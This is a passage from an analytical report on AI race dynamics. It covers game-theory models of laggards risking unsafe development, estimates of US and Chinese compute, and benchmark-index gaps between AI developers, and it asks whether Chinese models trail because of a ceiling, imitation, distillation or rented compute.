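The two models differ only in that last case, when the laggard is capable and the rivalry is bitter. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader knows exactly how safe it can be and still win, and the laggard never overtakes it. In the later model, a laggard can win by taking a risk, which is more realistic for research whose results are hard to predict. Helping a laggard catch up could therefore reduce the danger between hostile states that are already fairly close, but increase it between states that are less hostile.

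*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support to the idea that laggards gamble. Participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often. Participants also responded to what their opponent had done in the previous round. Players in a simple game have much less at stake than governments or companies, so the result is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

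*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game of this type in which safe development moves a company forward by 1 step per round and unsafe development by 1.5. The race lasts nine rounds on average. The leader at the end receives the prize, and tied leaders share it. If both companies always choose safety, they tie. If one of them makes a single unsafe choice, it wins the whole prize instead of half, unless the added risk causes a setback. Sharing the prize after a tie does little to discourage risk-taking when such a small lead breaks the tie.

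## Are AI developers converging while their compute stays unequal?

The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, yet the best Chinese model of July 2026 scored about as well as the best American model of that March. This four-month gap could mean that both sides are nearing a ceiling. Fast progress, copied methods or rented computers could also explain it without a ceiling.

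### Who has the compute

Huawei, China's biggest AI chip developer, has one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that the site has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye used the cooling equipment visible in satellite images to work out how much power the buildings could use, then combined this with figures for Huawei's chip sales. Their estimate is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, with an interval of roughly 3% to 12%.

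Comparing single sites exaggerates the national gap. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Smuggling makes the Chinese figure uncertain. Epoch's median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total. If the 10% leaves out all of those chips, China's share is closer to 15% and the American lead closer to fivefold.

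China is shorter of chips than of buildings or electricity. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity of all kinds in China and 56 in the United States, only 2.3 times as much. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of such memory, its output in 2028 would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

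Company totals are harder to establish because, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out, most leading developers don't own the chips they use. Anthropic, for example, uses SpaceX's older site, Colossus 1. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at that point and Anthropic significantly less. Those two and xAI together probably had under 4 million of the world's 16 million.

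### How much of it goes into one model

Installed capacity is a poor measure of the size of any single training run. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) adds that public estimates of the company's training compute have usually been too high.

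The total reportedly includes reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that follows a model's initial training on text. A commenter replying to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that the word "most" allows for the possibility that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more.

Even with a shortage of chips, one large Chinese site could easily complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a well-run training job might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, Horinger could complete the run in about five weeks if it did nothing else, and Colossus 2 could do it in under three days. Horinger might take longer in practice, because Huawei's chips may achieve a lower percentage and the site has many customers.

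Developers also need compute to serve customers and run experiments. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies using much of their compute to find out which training methods work best before they commit to a long, costly run. It gives xAI's Grok 4 as an example of size without a matching benefit. xAI trained it on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller rivals.

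A country with more compute can also run more copies of its models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares AI systems to employees and argues that a tenfold American lead in compute would let the United States put about ten times as many to work. Two countries could therefore tie on the quality of their best models while one used its model to do far more research and business.

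### Gaps on one index

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index to compare developers on a common scale. The method resembles the Rasch model, and the index has no maximum. Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025. The 90% interval for most recent models extends two or three points either way.

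The table shows each developer's best score a year apart, taken from Epoch's list up to the start of August 2026.

| Developer | Best score, 7 August 2025 | Points behind leader | Best score, 2 August 2026 | Points behind leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 150.0 | 0 | 161.7 | 0.8 |
| Anthropic | 144.4 | 5.6 | 162.5 | 0 |
| Google | 145.8 | 4.2 | 154.6 | 7.9 |
| xAI | 146.9 | 3.1 | 153.9 | 8.6 |
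| Meta | 133.0 | 17.0 | 154.3 | 8.2 |
| Alibaba | 144.8 | 5.2 | 156.4 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek | 142.0 | 8.0 | 154.4 | 8.1 |
| Moonshot | 140.6 | 9.4 | 157.3 | 5.2 |

The American companies did not converge as a group. Anthropic caught up with OpenAI, and the 0.8-point gap between them is far too small to show which was better. Meta halved its distance from the leader, while Google and xAI fell further behind. Google's position probably looks worse than it was, because its latest full-size model on the list dated from February and Gemini 4 had not yet appeared.

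Compute doesn't explain the order. Google and Meta are among the five companies that own most of the world's AI chips, yet both were well behind Anthropic, which had much less compute than OpenAI only months earlier. Meta was also well behind on the Artificial Analysis index. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on it and Meta's Muse Wonder scored 44, although Meta also has a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full. That index and Epoch's use different scales, so their point gaps aren't directly comparable.

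The next table compares China and the United States on five dates when a Chinese model set a new national record. The last column shows how much earlier an American model first scored at least as high, counting Google DeepMind as American.

| Date | Chinese model | Score | Best American score | Gap in points | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 139.7 | 142.7 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
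| July 2025 | Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 144.8 | 147.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 146.5 | 153.1 | 6.6 | 7.5 |
| May 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.6 | 161.7 | 8.2 | 5.2 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 162.5 | 5.2 | 4.4 |

By either measure, the gap was wider in July 2026 than in January 2025. But both dates make the Chinese developers look better, because they come just after those developers had narrowed the gap. The day before Moonshot released Kimi K3, the best Chinese model was 8.9 points behind. A trend based on a few releases therefore depends heavily on which ones it includes.

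Comparing closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download, now largely repeats the comparison between the two countries, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. In July 2024 Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B was one point behind the best closed model. Two years later Kimi K3, also open-weight, was five points behind. The margins of error are wide, so the real change could be much smaller or larger. Fogelson and colleagues note that cheaper open-weight models have often matched expensive closed ones within a year, but they describe the evidence on whether the gap is shrinking as sparse and mixed.

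Epoch has since changed how it calculates the index, so current scores may differ slightly from those above. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new method gives better-justified margins of error.

### Scales that give opposite answers

Between December 2025 and May 2026, China's gap with the United States grew from 6.6 to 8.2 points but shrank from seven and a half months to five. The gap can grow in points while shrinking in time if the leader speeds up, as the United States did. The best American score rose by 8.6 points in the five months to late April; at the average rate since September 2024, it would have risen by about six.

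Older tests give a much stronger impression of convergence. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 reported that the American lead on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 17.5 percentage points at the end of 2023 to 0.3 a year later. On Epoch's index, the lead barely changed over the same year, from 9.2 points to 9.6. Models were nearing the highest score they could get on MMLU. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, according to Understanding AI, so scoring much above 93% is impossible without cheating. Between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-4.1 in 2025, OpenAI's models gained only 3.8 points on MMLU but 11 on Epoch's index.

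The gap between developers also depends on the type of task. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and found the largest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek's best model.

Loss, the measure on which the theory of convergence rests, can rank two models in the opposite order to their capabilities. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives figures from Kaplan's article. After initial training on text, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3, but GPT-4.5 scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index and o3 scored 149. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. The differences came from reinforcement learning, which this loss doesn't measure. Losses also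 can't show how close two companies are, because each company calculates them on its own data.

### How a sevenfold gap becomes a few months

Rapid progress turns a large difference in compute into a short delay, even without a ceiling. Suppose capability depends only on effective compute, which grows at the same rate for both rivals, and the leader always has the same multiple of the follower's. Then

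delay in years = ln(compute ratio) / ln(yearly growth in effective compute).

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that better algorithms improve efficiency about sixfold a year. At that rate, a compute ratio of 7.2 (72% divided by 10%) gives a delay of 13 months. Training compute may grow as well. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that quarterly sales of computing power have grown 2.5-fold a year. If training compute grows at the same rate, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and the delay falls to nine months.

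The last three Chinese records came after a delay of four to eight months. That would correspond to a two- to fivefold gap in effective compute, rather than the sevenfold gap in national totals. Chinese developers have therefore done better than those totals predict, but the difference to explain is only a few months of delay.

Falling costs have a similar effect on people who only run models. Epoch estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a customer with a tenth of the budget can buy the same score about 11 months later, however much the best models have improved by then.

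The countries' largest training runs could be less unequal than their stocks of chips, which would partly explain why the delay between them is shorter than expected. Kaplan's disclosure supports this explanation. It also suggests that compute matters for research as well as for training large models, since he says algorithmic progress has contributed most to the recent growth in capabilities, yet calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If a company spends most of its research compute on discovering methods, a rival that learns those methods can avoid much of that computation.

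DeepSeek's progress around the end of 2024 shows how much a change in training method can improve performance without a larger base model. DeepSeek-V3 was 9.6 points behind OpenAI's o1 on Epoch's index. Less than four weeks later, DeepSeek released R1, which it had built by training the same base model to reason, and the gap fell to three points.

Methods also spread from China to the United States. The forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* lists at least ten techniques that Chinese developers published with DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2. American companies can adopt these while keeping their own discoveries secret. Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its peers, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

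Shared methods can help the leader more than the follower. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses techniques whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. In his invented example, one technique makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Publishing it would widen the gap between a small laboratory and a large company. It would have much less effect on the gap between leading Chinese and American developers, whose training runs are closer in size.

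A follower can also train its model on a stronger model's answers, which developers call distillation. This lets the follower learn from the results of the leader's experiments without knowing how the leader ran them. How much distillation has contributed to Chinese models is not publicly known. It can bring a model close to the one it copies but offers no obvious way to surpass it, and no Chinese model on Epoch's list had the highest score when it came out. This is weak evidence of distillation, because ordinary competition with less compute would produce the same pattern.

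Rented computers could also account for some of the difference, because national totals count chips by location. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, from May 2026, notes that export rules put no cap on how much computing power Chinese customers could use remotely, even on chips more advanced than China could import. Nobody has published how much they use. If Chinese developers rented as much computing power as they had at home, the American lead would fall from 7.2-fold to about threefold, and the predicted delay would fall to five to seven months.

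### Signs of a widening gap

Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that if Moonshot loses such access entirely, it expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more. At the average American pace of 14 index points a year, a six-month delay would leave it another seven points behind by its next release. The newspaper also named a crackdown on distillation as a threat to Chinese AI development.

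The leading American companies may also be speeding up. AP (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to an independent analysis by METR. Cotra (2026) concludes from the same analysis, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI. If the leader's pace doubled and a rival stayed five months behind, the gap in points would also double.

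Public scores may understate the American lead. Anthropic's charts include three models from August, September and November 2026 that it has not released. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, the November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2 on Anthropic's index. Chinese developers may also have unreleased models, but they have not published comparable charts.

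### Telling a ceiling from imitation

A ceiling and imitation can both bring a follower close to the leader, but they predict different things about what happens next.

| Observation | If both are near a ceiling | If the follower is imitating | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader's progress on a scale without a maximum | Slows | Continues | It has sped up |
| The follower's position | Draws level and stays there | Trails by some delay | It has trailed |
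| The leader keeps its best model private | The gap stays small | The gap grows | Too early to tell |
| The follower can no longer copy the leader's outputs | It still catches up | It falls behind | No published test |

The first row provides the best evidence against a general ceiling. Epoch AI found that the top score on its index grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before, and the speedup began around April 2024. A general ceiling would have slowed the leaders first, since they are nearest to it. Individual tests such as MMLU and many everyday uses of AI can still have ceilings.

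METR estimates that the loss of OpenAI's models, meaning their error in predicting text, has fallen between four and ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, without a matching acceleration in measured capabilities. Researchers don't agree on why. Better text prediction may be bringing smaller gains in ability, as one would expect near some kinds of ceiling. Or the capability tests may be missing part of the improvement, or reinforcement learning may not have advanced as quickly.

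The new rule on rented chips will partly test whether Chinese developers have reached a ceiling. If their progress slows when they lose that compute, they were still benefiting from it. If their progress continues unchanged, the result will be ambiguous, because they might have found other chips or better algorithms.

A cleaner experiment would train models the same way but with different amounts of compute, then compare them on hard tasks absent from their training data. Near a ceiling, a tenfold increase in compute would barely improve the results. If it still brought large gains, the small gaps between rivals would have to come from something else, such as copying. Large developers are well placed to run this experiment, but Kaplan notes that they rarely publish even their loss curves.
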